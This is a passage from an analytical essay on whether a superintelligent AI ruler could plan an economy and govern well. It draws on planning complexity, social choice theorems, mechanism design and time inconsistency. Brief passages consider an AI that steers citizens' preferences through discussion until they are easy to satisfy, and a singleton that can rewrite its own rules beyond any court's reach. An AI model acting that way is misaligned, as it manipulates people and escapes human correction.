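If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, *n*, the computation required grows roughly as *n*^3.5. Doubling the size of the plan multiplies the computation by 2^3.5, or about 11, and a plan a thousand times larger requires about 30 billion times as much.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. In 2012 good commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two quantities. With a thousand locations, the total rises to 12 billion and the solving time rises from one second to about a thousand years.

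Settling for a slightly worse plan saves very little time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the permitted error. Shalizi knew of no method that made computing the prices alone, as Lange's followers might prefer, easier than computing the whole plan. Planners could split the economy into pieces and optimise each separately, but the pieces would then behave much like firms and need something like a market to coordinate them. He cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can come close to a set of equilibrium prices much faster, in time proportional to *n*², although the prices depend on who trades first.

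Some readers objected that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that planning was easy. Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott's 1990 method starts from a finished list of what to produce and only one way of making each item. A canteen can easily add up the flour it needs once it has chosen its menu, but choosing the menu is the hard part. Shalizi also concedes that the difficulties of planning are about "scale, not principle". That matters a great deal for a superintelligence, which would presumably have much better computers and better methods.

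Progress in this field has been very fast. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speed-up of about 43 million times. Another speed-up of that size would reduce Shalizi's thousand years to about twelve minutes. But if including places and dates made the plan a million times larger instead of a thousand, solving it would still take hundreds of thousands of years. The calculation shows that a planner can use up almost any amount of computing power by adding detail, but it doesn't set a firm limit.

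In November 2026 OpenAI's AI also solved one of the main open problems about linear programming by finding a strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older guarantees allowed the number of steps to grow with the number of digits in the data, and the new one doesn't. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, counts the result among several major AI-driven advances in the subject. The algorithm may still be too slow for a plan with 12 billion quantities, since a polynomial can grow steeply. But the result is a reason not to base a case against AI planners on the algorithms people had in 2012.

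### Plans with yes-or-no choices

Linear programming assumes that a planner can do a bit more or a bit less of anything. Real plans include many choices that don't work this way. A town either gets a hospital or doesn't, and an almost empty flight still needs a pilot. With 50 possible hospital sites there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and each further site doubles the number. Nobody has found a fast method that works on every problem of this kind.

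Two well-known conjectures concern how hard such problems are. The first, P ≠ NP, is roughly that for some problems whose answers are easy to check, no method can find the answer in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*^3.5. The second, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is stronger. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a long list of simple conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis is that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed positive *c*, where *n* is now the number of variables, so this minimum doubles each time the number of variables rises by a certain fixed amount.

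OpenAI's AI refuted the stronger hypothesis in October 2026 with a method whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that. An argument that planning must be hard loses its support if it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or on its "strong" version, which was also refuted. For example, theorists had used the hypothesis to show that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that this may still be true, but it now needs another proof. The blog post adds that the result brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of towns. P versus NP remains open, so arguments that rely only on P ≠ NP are unaffected. Shalizi's thousand-year estimate is also unaffected, because linear programming was never one of the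 exponentially hard problems.

The refutation also has no direct practical use. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Hardness results of this kind are a weak objection to an AI ruler, because they concern perfect solutions in the worst case. The best method guaranteed to solve the travelling salesman problem takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n towns, which is impractical for even a few hundred. Yet in 2006 William Cook and his collaborators proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow says that, apart from code-breaking, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need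 P = NP. An arrangement of hospitals within one percent of the best would be good enough for a government, which is more likely to go wrong by miscounting the patients.

### Collecting the facts

One Soviet-era researcher complained that he spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data and only 10 percent modelling, according to a 1973 book quoted by Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*. An AI could do most of that cleaning. Random errors in what remained would do limited harm, because methods exist for planning under random error that do well on average. Lies are worse. A factory manager who expects a higher target next year has good reason to understate what the factory can make, and Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with that. (People have similar reasons to misreport what they want, which would trouble a ruler of any intelligence.)

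The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Now the till records every sale, and a model at headquarters can find the pattern. AI can also capture some unspoken skills, for instance by learning from transcripts how a firm's best staff handle difficult calls. Once knowledge is in a database, anyone with access can copy it at almost no cost.

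Their model uses the example of a café chain in which a manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the café, she benefits from that effort even if she later falls out with the chain, so she tries harder. When she can't pass her knowledge on, letting her own the café increases her effort without reducing headquarters' incentive to make its own. This restates Hayek's conclusion that control should go to the person who has the knowledge. But if AI can copy the knowledge to headquarters, headquarters can run the cafés together and gain from coordinating them.

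In a chain of *N* cafés, suppose that headquarters can handle information from only *K* of them. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters coordinates her café with others. Let α be how much of that effort's value she could get on her own, as a fraction of what she and headquarters get with her café alone. With cafés that are alike, central ownership is sure to be better if

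λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, if headquarters can handle five, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as productive before the condition holds. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, 1.24 times is enough. The argument therefore requires that the important knowledge can be copied, that central capacity keeps up with it, and that coordination produces large gains.

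Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also support their argument with historical examples. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie company used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide what each shop stocked. Independent shops' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, though many things other than better information could explain the decline.

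These companies are a poor model for a government that plans everything. Davidson, following earlier economists, argues that planning inside a firm works only because markets exist outside it. Walmart can tell whether a lorry is worth its cost because other people also buy lorries, and it learns what shoppers want because they can go elsewhere. A planner that had replaced all the other shops would have much more data on what people took from the shelves, but less evidence about what they would have preferred. The companies are a better model for a government that plans only part of the economy, such as its own hospitals, and can look at prices in the rest.

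Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list objections to their own argument. Models trained on past data do worst on rare cases, where mistakes can be most serious, and people still notice things on the spot that no sensor records. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions for itself because a signal takes at least four minutes to get there and back. They reply that most of these advantages of local decision-making should shrink as AI improves. That seems right for tills and warehouses, and signal delay hardly matters to a town council. A more awkward problem, raised in their abstract, is that centralisation may reduce people's incentive to invest in their own skills. If the café manager no longer gains from learning what the neighbourhood likes, she may stop learning it, and headquarters will have nothing new to copy.

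### Facts that nobody has yet

Davidson argues that AI fails because the most important economic knowledge doesn't yet exist to be collected. He borrows the economist Peter Boettke's distinction between information, the stock of what people already know, and knowledge, the flow of new things they learn by acting. Before a town had its first sushi bar, for example, nobody could have reliably found out from a survey how many residents would become regulars, because most of them had never tasted sushi.

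The values in a plan have the same problem. The workshop's planners needed to say how many nappies a towel was worth, and a national plan needs such a figure for every product in every place. Shalizi notes that a human planner would have to make most of them up. A superintelligence could make far better guesses from people's past behaviour, but people often discover what they want only when they see the options and the prices, and they change their minds after living with the result. Shalizi thinks unregulated markets give the whims of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor, but he still considers what sells and what doesn't to be essential feedback, and he thinks nobody has proposed an equally informative substitute.

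Davidson's conclusion goes too far, because he treats AI as something that only analyses data collected beforehand. An AI could also run experiments. It could open the sushi bar, or try a new bus route in one district and compare the results with a district left unchanged, as a good government already does. Lange's planning board also worked by trial and error. But intelligence can't shorten the time people take to live through a policy. Even in the best trial a superintelligence could design, a primary school reform would take six or seven years to carry one class from beginning to end.

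A ruler that wants this kind of knowledge also has to let people do things it doesn't expect, such as starting businesses it thinks foolish and refusing things it thought they would like. The premise about knowledge is therefore fairly plausible for a government that sets rules, runs some services and watches what people do, and much less plausible for one that decides everything in advance. Even Alexander's "God" could leave the bakeries alone, and an intelligent ruler might well see why it should. A good part of the economy's success would then come from decisions the ruler didn't make.

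### When a forecast changes behaviour

People also react to what a government does with its knowledge. Economists once noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments hoped to buy more jobs by accepting higher prices. Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such a pattern might not survive being used. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

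Suppose unemployment is 5 percent and everyone expects 2 percent inflation. If the government produces 4 percent inflation instead, wages lag behind prices, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls to 4 percent. But once workers expect 4 percent inflation and ask for matching pay rises, unemployment returns to 5 percent and inflation stays higher. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when people had different expectations. This is the Lucas critique, and it applies to any policy based on a pattern that depends on what people expect policy to be.

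Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a related warning that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for each rat's tail. Before the bounty, a tail would have been good evidence of a dead rat. But as the historian Michael Vann recounts, officials began to see live rats without tails, because catchers were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed. Some people were also farming rats.

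A superintelligence would know all this, and it would probably foresee the rat farms. It could also allow for people's reactions in its forecasts. Suppose that when the government predicts that a share *x* of holiday drivers will take the coast road, the share that actually takes it is 0.8 − 0.6*x*. A forecast of 80 percent scares away so many drivers that only 32 percent take the road, but a forecast of 50 percent is exactly right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of this sort exists as long as people's response doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. So reacting to forecasts doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and the way they react can change.

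It could change very quickly in an economy where everybody has an advanced AI. In France, unusually many firms stop at 49 employees because extra regulations begin at 50. Splitting a firm in two to stay under a limit costs a lot in lawyers and management today, so most owners don't bother. If an AI assistant could do it overnight for almost nothing, a rule that had worked for years might fail within a week. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a version of this problem, a "red queen" scenario in which machines can multiply the number of situations that other machines have to consider. In the café formula, if AI doubles both the number of units and the number that headquarters can handle, *N*/*K* stays the same. How much a ruler gained would depend on how far its AI was ahead of everybody else's.

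Some people will also want to be unpredictable. If a smuggler chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, a customs service with one patrol will catch him half the time at best, however clever it is. Commuters usually have no such motive and may be glad for the government to know when they need a train, so this limit matters more for tax evasion and war than for train timetables.

### How far ahead anyone can see

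Even without people, some systems are very hard to forecast. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from figures that he had rounded to three decimal places, and before long its weather bore no resemblance to the first run. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow exponentially. If an error of size *e* doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *E* that ruins the forecast after

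*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days

If forecast errors double every two days, doubling the accuracy of the measurements extends a useful forecast by two days, and making them a thousand times as accurate extends it by only about twenty days. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists generally put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

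Chaos makes it impossible to predict whether it will rain in Madrid on a given day next spring, but we can still predict that July will be hotter than January. Governments mostly need forecasts of the second kind, about averages and probabilities. To decide how high to build a sea wall, they need to know the chance of a severe flood over the next fifty years, not its date. A superintelligence could probably estimate that chance much better than people can. It could also revise its plans more often as new measurements came in.

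It is less clear that economies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, because their records are short and outside shocks keep interrupting them. But some of those shocks begin with very small events, such as a mutation in one virus or an argument between two generals, and a ruler can't measure everything in every laboratory and barracks. It would therefore need spare hospital beds and full grain stores for events it had not foreseen. A planner that had optimised everything for the expected future would have no such reserves.

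## Limits that bind a ruler of any intelligence

Several theorems from economics and political theory contradict the third premise, that nothing else stands in the way of a ruler with sound judgement, good forecasts and full grain stores. They hold however intelligent the ruler is, because the obstacles come from the citizens, who want different things, keep facts to themselves and act on what they expect the ruler to do. But each theorem depends on certain conditions, so an advocate of handover can reasonably ask whether a superintelligence could remove one of those conditions, and what the people it governs would lose if it did.

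### Majorities that go round in circles

Take a town with three citizens and enough money for one of three policies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | hospital | railway | tax cut |
| Ben | railway | tax cut | hospital |
| Chloe | tax cut | hospital | railway |

A town's three citizens must choose between a hospital, a railway and a tax cut. Ana and Chloe prefer the hospital to the railway, Ana and Ben prefer the railway to the tax cut, and Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Whatever the town chooses, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. Each citizen's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a loop. This is known as a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

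Suppose most people in a town prefer a hospital to a railway, most prefer the railway to a tax cut, and most prefer the tax cut to the hospital. A superintelligence can't find the policy that the majority likes best, because there isn't one. Somebody still has to choose, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the town first votes between the hospital and the railway, the hospital wins and then loses to the tax cut. Starting with the railway and the tax cut leads to the hospital, and starting with the tax cut and the hospital leads to the railway. A ruler that had promised only to carry out the majority's wishes could therefore pick any of the three without breaking its promise.

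With three citizens and three policies, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that cycles can be much rarer if people's preferences depart even slightly from that random pattern, as real ones do. So a government may not face cycles very often.

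### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the town just needs a better rule than majority voting. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, asked which rules could turn citizens' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. He wanted a rule to meet five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings the citizens have.
2. It puts all the options in order, with ties if necessary, and never goes round in a circle.
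3. If every citizen prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how the citizens rank those two.
5. No single citizen gets their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the second, and other rules fail other conditions. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) strengthens the link with Condorcet by showing that the four conditions other than the second together lead to a cycle through every available option.

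According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow called his conditions "value judgments". A ruler can drop one, but it gives up something people had reason to want. The simplest escape for a powerful AI would be to use a fixed ranking of its own. It wouldn't be a dictator in Arrow's sense, since it isn't one of the citizens, but it would fail the third condition, because it would sometimes refuse the town something everyone wanted. That isn't always wrong. If two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, a ruler that knows the odds has a good reason to stop them, but few unanimous wishes rest on a mistake like that.

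Dropping the first condition is more promising. Arrow included it because people usually have to choose a rule before they know what everybody wants, and a superintelligence might already know. It would often find that people's preferences follow a single scale. Suppose a town must choose a speed limit of 20, 30 or 40 miles an hour. People who want 20 will probably prefer 30 to 40, and people who want 40 will probably prefer 30 to 20. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all place the options on the same scale, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins.

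Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences can't be arranged along a single line, however, even if the ruler knows them perfectly. The ruler could try to change their preferences. Limited evidence from experiments in which citizens discuss an issue before voting suggests that discussion can bring their views closer to a single line. A superintelligence might lead such discussions extremely well, but if it kept talking to people until their wishes were easy to satisfy, it would be partly choosing those wishes itself.

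The ruler could also ask for more than rankings. Suppose citizens grade each policy as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and society ranks policies by their middle grade. With an odd number of citizens, this method can meet versions of all five conditions. Late in his life, Arrow accepted that grading allows possibilities that his theorem does not cover. But grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". Otherwise, a closely related theorem applies. A superintelligence might be better than people at spotting who grades harshly, but it would then be comparing how strongly different people feel, which raises other difficulties.

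In 1970, Amartya Sen found another conflict, between granting unanimous wishes and leaving people some decisions of their own. In his example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. If Lewd decides about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If Prude decides about his, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular. Some critics think Sen described rights wrongly. If he didn't, then as long as people have preferences about each other's private choices, any ruler must sometimes either interfere in a private choice or refuse something that everyone wants.

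### Ballots that reward lying

Arrow's theorem assumes that the ruler has people's true rankings, but voters may have reasons to submit false ones. Suppose a council of three must choose which of four options to build on an empty plot. Each member ranks the options, and an option gets four points for each first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. This method, the Borda count, does not meet Arrow's fourth condition.

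| | Honest points for the pool | Honest points for the library | Points for the pool if Dina lies | Points for the library if Dina lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Emil | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Farah | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The other options, a market and a car park, come third and fourth on every honest list. The pool wins if everyone votes honestly. But Dina, who prefers the library, can make the library win by ranking the pool last. When someone raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

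Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no method of counting votes completely solves the problem. If a rule accepts any rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and lets at least three options win, then either one voter always determines the winner or some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to drawing one ballot at random, because the rankings alone no longer determine the winner. Nobody has a reason to lie under that method, but few people would want their government to use it to set tax rates.

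In practice, voters often can't exploit these opportunities, because they would have to know how others were going to vote and then work out the best lie, which is computationally hard under some voting rules. AI would probably weaken that protection. If every citizen had an assistant that could forecast an election and recommend a ballot, finding a useful lie would become easy. Computational hardness is no more of an obstacle here than in planning, because an assistant could succeed in most elections without a method that always worked.

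Voting against one's true ranking isn't always harmful, though. In the 2000 American presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader, who had little chance of winning, voted for Al Gore because they preferred him to George W. Bush. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* argues that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge elections by the total benefit to voters instead of by conditions like Arrow's. This argument requires adding up benefits to different people, which Arrow had thought impossible.

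### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow wrote that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense", so he allowed his rules to use only people's rankings of the options. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) therefore treats his theorem as a limit on what anyone can do with restricted information. Sen showed that to escape this limit, a ruler who knows how strongly each person feels must also be able to compare the feelings or well-being of different people.

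People make such comparisons all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Suppose the ruler does the same for the town, giving each citizen's favourite policy a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0.

| | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
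| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Ana's 0.5 for the railway means she likes it as much as a coin toss between the hospital and the tax cut. The hospital now has the largest total, and there is no longer a cycle.

Harsanyi gave a much deeper reason for adding utilities in 1955. His aggregation theorem supposes that the good of each person, and the good of society, both obey the standard rules for rational choice between gambles. It also supposes that a gamble at least as good for everyone is at least as good for society, and better for society if it is better for anyone. It then follows that

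overall good = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

where each *u* is one person's utility, measured through gambles as Ana's was, and each *a* is a positive weight. Any ruler that accepts the conditions must rank policies as if it were adding up a sum of this kind, even if it has never done the arithmetic.

But the theorem leaves the weights open, and a small change in them can change the decision. If Ben counts 1.2 times as much as Ana or Chloe, the railway scores 1.7 and beats the hospital's 1.6. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against other critics but accepts this objection. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* reaches the same result for a friendly AI, which maximises such a sum "for some set of scalars", meaning some set of weights. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea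 that an AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more.)

Harsanyi thought that comparing different people's utility was mainly a matter of psychology. In his view, a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on characteristics such as upbringing and temperament, and the psychological laws governing this dependence are the same for everyone. Our comparisons go wrong because we know so little about those laws, but there is still a fact to estimate. If he is right, a superintelligence could make these comparisons far better than any minister, because it could know much more psychology. Harsanyi admitted that some cases were hard, and he wasn't sure that an outsider could ever tell whether admirers of a very obscure style of abstract art truly enjoyed it or were fooling themselves.

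Psychology doesn't settle everything, however. The table gives every citizen the same distance between best and worst, which seems less fair if one is content with cheap food and another is miserable without caviar. Someone also has to decide whether to judge policies by total welfare. Suppose that, on a scale everybody accepts, one policy leaves Ana at 9 and Ben at 2, and another leaves Ana at 5 and Ben at 4. The first has the higher total, 11 against 9. The second is better for whoever is worse off, which is the standard the philosopher John Rawls thought a society should use. A ruler could know Ana's and Ben's minds perfectly and still not know whether to side with Harsanyi or Rawls.

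The conditions of Harsanyi's theorem are also disputed. The economist Peter Diamond questioned whether society's choices should follow the same rules about gambles as an individual's. If two equally sick patients need one kidney, many people think a coin toss is fairer than just giving it to one of them, but an equally weighted sum of their utilities treats the two procedures as equally good. Sen and John Weymark objected that utility measured through gambles may not be well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so this last dispute is largely about what the word means.

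Adding a condition that everyone counts equally does produce equal weights, and most people would probably accept it in principle. It is still a moral condition, and a superintelligence couldn't deduce it from the facts. Citizens could choose the weights themselves and leave the AI to apply them, which would keep the value judgement in human hands. They would then need a way to agree on the weights, and if they voted on three or more proposals, Arrow's theorem would apply to that vote too. (A single agency that ranks its projects by cost, speed and fairness faces a similar problem.)

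### What buyers and sellers hide

Another limit applies even when everyone agrees that the only goal is to make people better off. Suppose a seller has a bicycle that a buyer wants. Each privately values it at between £0 and £100, with every value equally likely. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values the bicycle more than the seller does. The average gain would then be £16.67 per pair, counting pairs that don't trade as zero.

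Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no scheme can ensure a buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, if the scheme also has to meet three requirements. Buyer and seller must have no reason to lie about their values, neither may expect to lose by taking part, and the scheme can't rely on outside money. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.

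Suppose the buyer pays the value the seller states, and the seller receives the value the buyer states. Neither can gain by lying, because each person's statement affects only whether they trade, not the price. If the buyer values the bicycle at £60 and the seller at £50, the buyer pays £50 and the seller receives £60. Somebody else has to supply the missing £10, which is the whole gain from the trade. On average the shortfall is £16.67 per pair.

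A cleverer form of haggling doesn't help. For any procedure, we can imagine a trustworthy machine that asks both people for their true values and then haggles for each of them as well as they would have themselves. Neither would have a reason to lie to it, so the procedure is equivalent to one in which people report honestly. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers every procedure with honest reporting, so it also covers any that a superintelligence might invent.

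The best workable scheme gives up some of the trades. Let *b* be the buyer's value and *s* the seller's, as fractions of £100. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, set out the general budget condition, which for these evenly spread values says that

the average of 2(*b* − *s*) − 1, counting pairs that don't trade as zero, must not be negative

If every pair with *b* > *s* trades, the average is −1/6, the same shortfall as before. To raise it to zero while losing as little of the gains from trade as possible, the scheme has to block trades that would gain less than £25. The gap *d* between the two values has a density of 1 − *d*, so the expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every pair with *b* > *s* traded.

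| Scheme | Average gain per pair | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with values known | £16.67 | 100% |
| Best workable scheme | £14.06 | 84% |
| One side makes a final offer | £12.50 | 75% |

One way to reach the 84 percent is for the buyer and seller each to write down a price, and to trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer will bid low and the seller will ask high. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the bicycle at £60 offers about £48, and a seller who values it at £50 asks for about £58. They don't trade, though a sale at £55 would have left each £5 better off.

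Liu and colleagues prove that the best workable scheme achieves at least half of the ideal gain for any spread of values, but sometimes barely more than half. They assume the designer knows how values are spread across the population but not what a particular buyer or seller thinks the item is worth. Even with that knowledge, the best scheme is often hard to find. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021) says that it is typically impossible to put into practice, and that when people can compute it, it tends to be complicated and unintuitive. A superintelligence could probably use such schemes where people settle for simple offers. In the bicycle example, that would raise the gain from 75 to 84 percent of the ideal.

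To go further, the ruler would have to drop a requirement. It could pay the subsidy, but the taxes to fund it do some damage, and two friends could stage a fake sale in which the buyer says £100, the seller says £0, and they collect £100 between them. The ruler could also force people to take part. If nobody can refuse to join, some schemes make every worthwhile trade and balance their budget on average, but some people would expect to lose by them. Governments already do something similar when they force a family to sell a house in the way of a railway, though the family may well value it at far more than the market price.

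### Reading people's valuations

A superintelligence might try to get around the theorem by working out how much the buyer and seller each value the item. If it knew that the buyer's value was £60 and the seller's £50, it could set a price of £55. If it knew only that the buyer's value was between £60 and £70 and the seller's between £40 and £50, a price of £55 would still work every time, because the ranges don't overlap. If it knew only that both values were between £50 and £60, the original problem would remain, but the average loss would fall from £2.60 to 26p per pair.

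How well this works depends on whether people can fake or hide the evidence. If the AI watches how long a buyer looks at the bicycle, buyers will learn to look away. They can then mislead the AI with their gaze as easily as with their words, and the theorem applies again. The AI would do better with evidence that people can't control, such as their pulse, or that they left behind before they had a reason to hide it, such as old messages to friends. The more of this evidence the AI has, the more completely it escapes the theorem, but the less privacy people have.

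Privacy also protects a person's share of the gain. Any price between £50 and £60 gets the bicycle to the person who values it more, but the buyer would much rather pay £51 than £59. A ruler that knows everyone's limits can decide how every bargain turns out. A well-meaning ruler might split the gains fairly, but its records of those limits would be very valuable to a landlord or an employer who got hold of them. Some valuations also don't exist yet for a ruler to learn, as with the town that had never tasted sushi.

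For bicycles, a gain of £2.60 hardly justifies reading anyone's messages. The loss also tends to shrink in large markets, where no single buyer or seller has much influence on the price. The case for inference is stronger when there are only two parties, a lot is at stake, and neither party is a private person, as when two towns bargain over a river. A ruler could reasonably require both towns to open their water records and budgets to inspection, without learning how much a particular resident values her garden.

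### Promises that a good ruler would want to break

A ruler can also do badly because people know what it will do later. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would build expensive flood defences if people lived there. It announces that it won't build defences. People expect it to give in, so they build houses anyway, and the government then builds the defences. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to show that a government can make the best decision available at each point and still end up with an outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

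The two economists applied the same reasoning to inflation. Let *p* be inflation and *e* the inflation that people expect, both in percent. As in the example of the Lucas critique, unexpected inflation creates some extra jobs for a while. Suppose the government would like inflation to be one point higher than people expect, but also dislikes inflation itself, so that it wants to make this loss as small as possible:

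loss = (*p* − *e* − 1)² + *p*²

Once people have formed their expectation of inflation, *e*, the government's best choice of inflation is *p* = (*e* + 1)/2. If people expect no inflation, the government chooses 0.5 percent. But people can work this out, so they expect 0.5, and the government's best choice becomes 0.75. If they expect 0.75, it becomes 0.875. The process settles only at 1 percent, where the government's best choice is the rate people expect.

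| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government is bound to its promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People foresee that it will choose freely | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A government that is free to choose therefore does twice as badly as one that is bound. It gets inflation but no extra jobs, because the inflation surprises nobody. A promise alone doesn't help. If people believed it, the government could cut its loss to 0.5 by breaking it (second row), so they have good reason not to believe it.

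The problem arises even when policymakers know exactly what their actions will do and want the right things. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on conflicting preferences. Greater benevolence can make it worse, because the more certain people are that a kind ruler will rescue them from a flood, the more houses they will build beside the river.

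Kydland and Prescott proposed that governments follow rules, preferably simple ones, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them. They suggested that a legislature might pass rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. A government can also hand the choice of inflation to someone who cares only about keeping prices stable. That person chooses zero inflation whatever people expect, and society's loss is 1. Many countries have independent central banks partly for this reason, and an AI with a narrow goal could fill such a post without governing anything else.

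### Whether an AI could bind itself

An AI ruler might have some advantages in keeping promises. A human government can't bind the next one, and its ministers may care more about this year's election than about what happens in ten years, but an AI might stay in office for a very long time. In the inflation example, breaking a promise that people believe reduces the ruler's loss by 0.5, once. If people then never trusted the ruler again, its loss would be 2 instead of 1 in every later year. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the ruler values each year's welfare at least a third as much as the previous year's. A patient ruler would easily pass that test, and many human central banks already try to.

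It may also be possible to inspect an AI in ways that nobody can inspect a human official. Engineers could publish its decision rule, run copies of it through thousands of invented crises, and check whether it ever broke its word. AI systems might one day be able to verify one another's commitments. But citizens would have to know that the published system was the one in charge, and that it couldn't change itself. A singleton would find it especially hard to reassure them, since no court or rival could hold it to its promise. If it can rewrite its own rules, it is bound by that promise only as long as it wants to keep it. A very clever ruler may also be better at finding an honest-sounding reason to make an exception.

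The ruler could give up the ability to rewrite its rules, for example by giving the only means of changing them to people who act slowly. That would make its promises much more credible, but it would also delay the correction of mistakes. A ruler bound never to build flood defences would have to let a town flood if the river changed course and threatened houses that had stood safely for centuries. An exception for emergencies would help, but if the ruler alone could judge what counted as an emergency, people would again have reason to doubt its promises. A better solution for the flood plain is to ban houses before anyone builds them. A superintelligence might be good at finding solutions like this, which don't require anyone to believe a promise that a kind ruler would want to break.

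### Imperfect rulers compared

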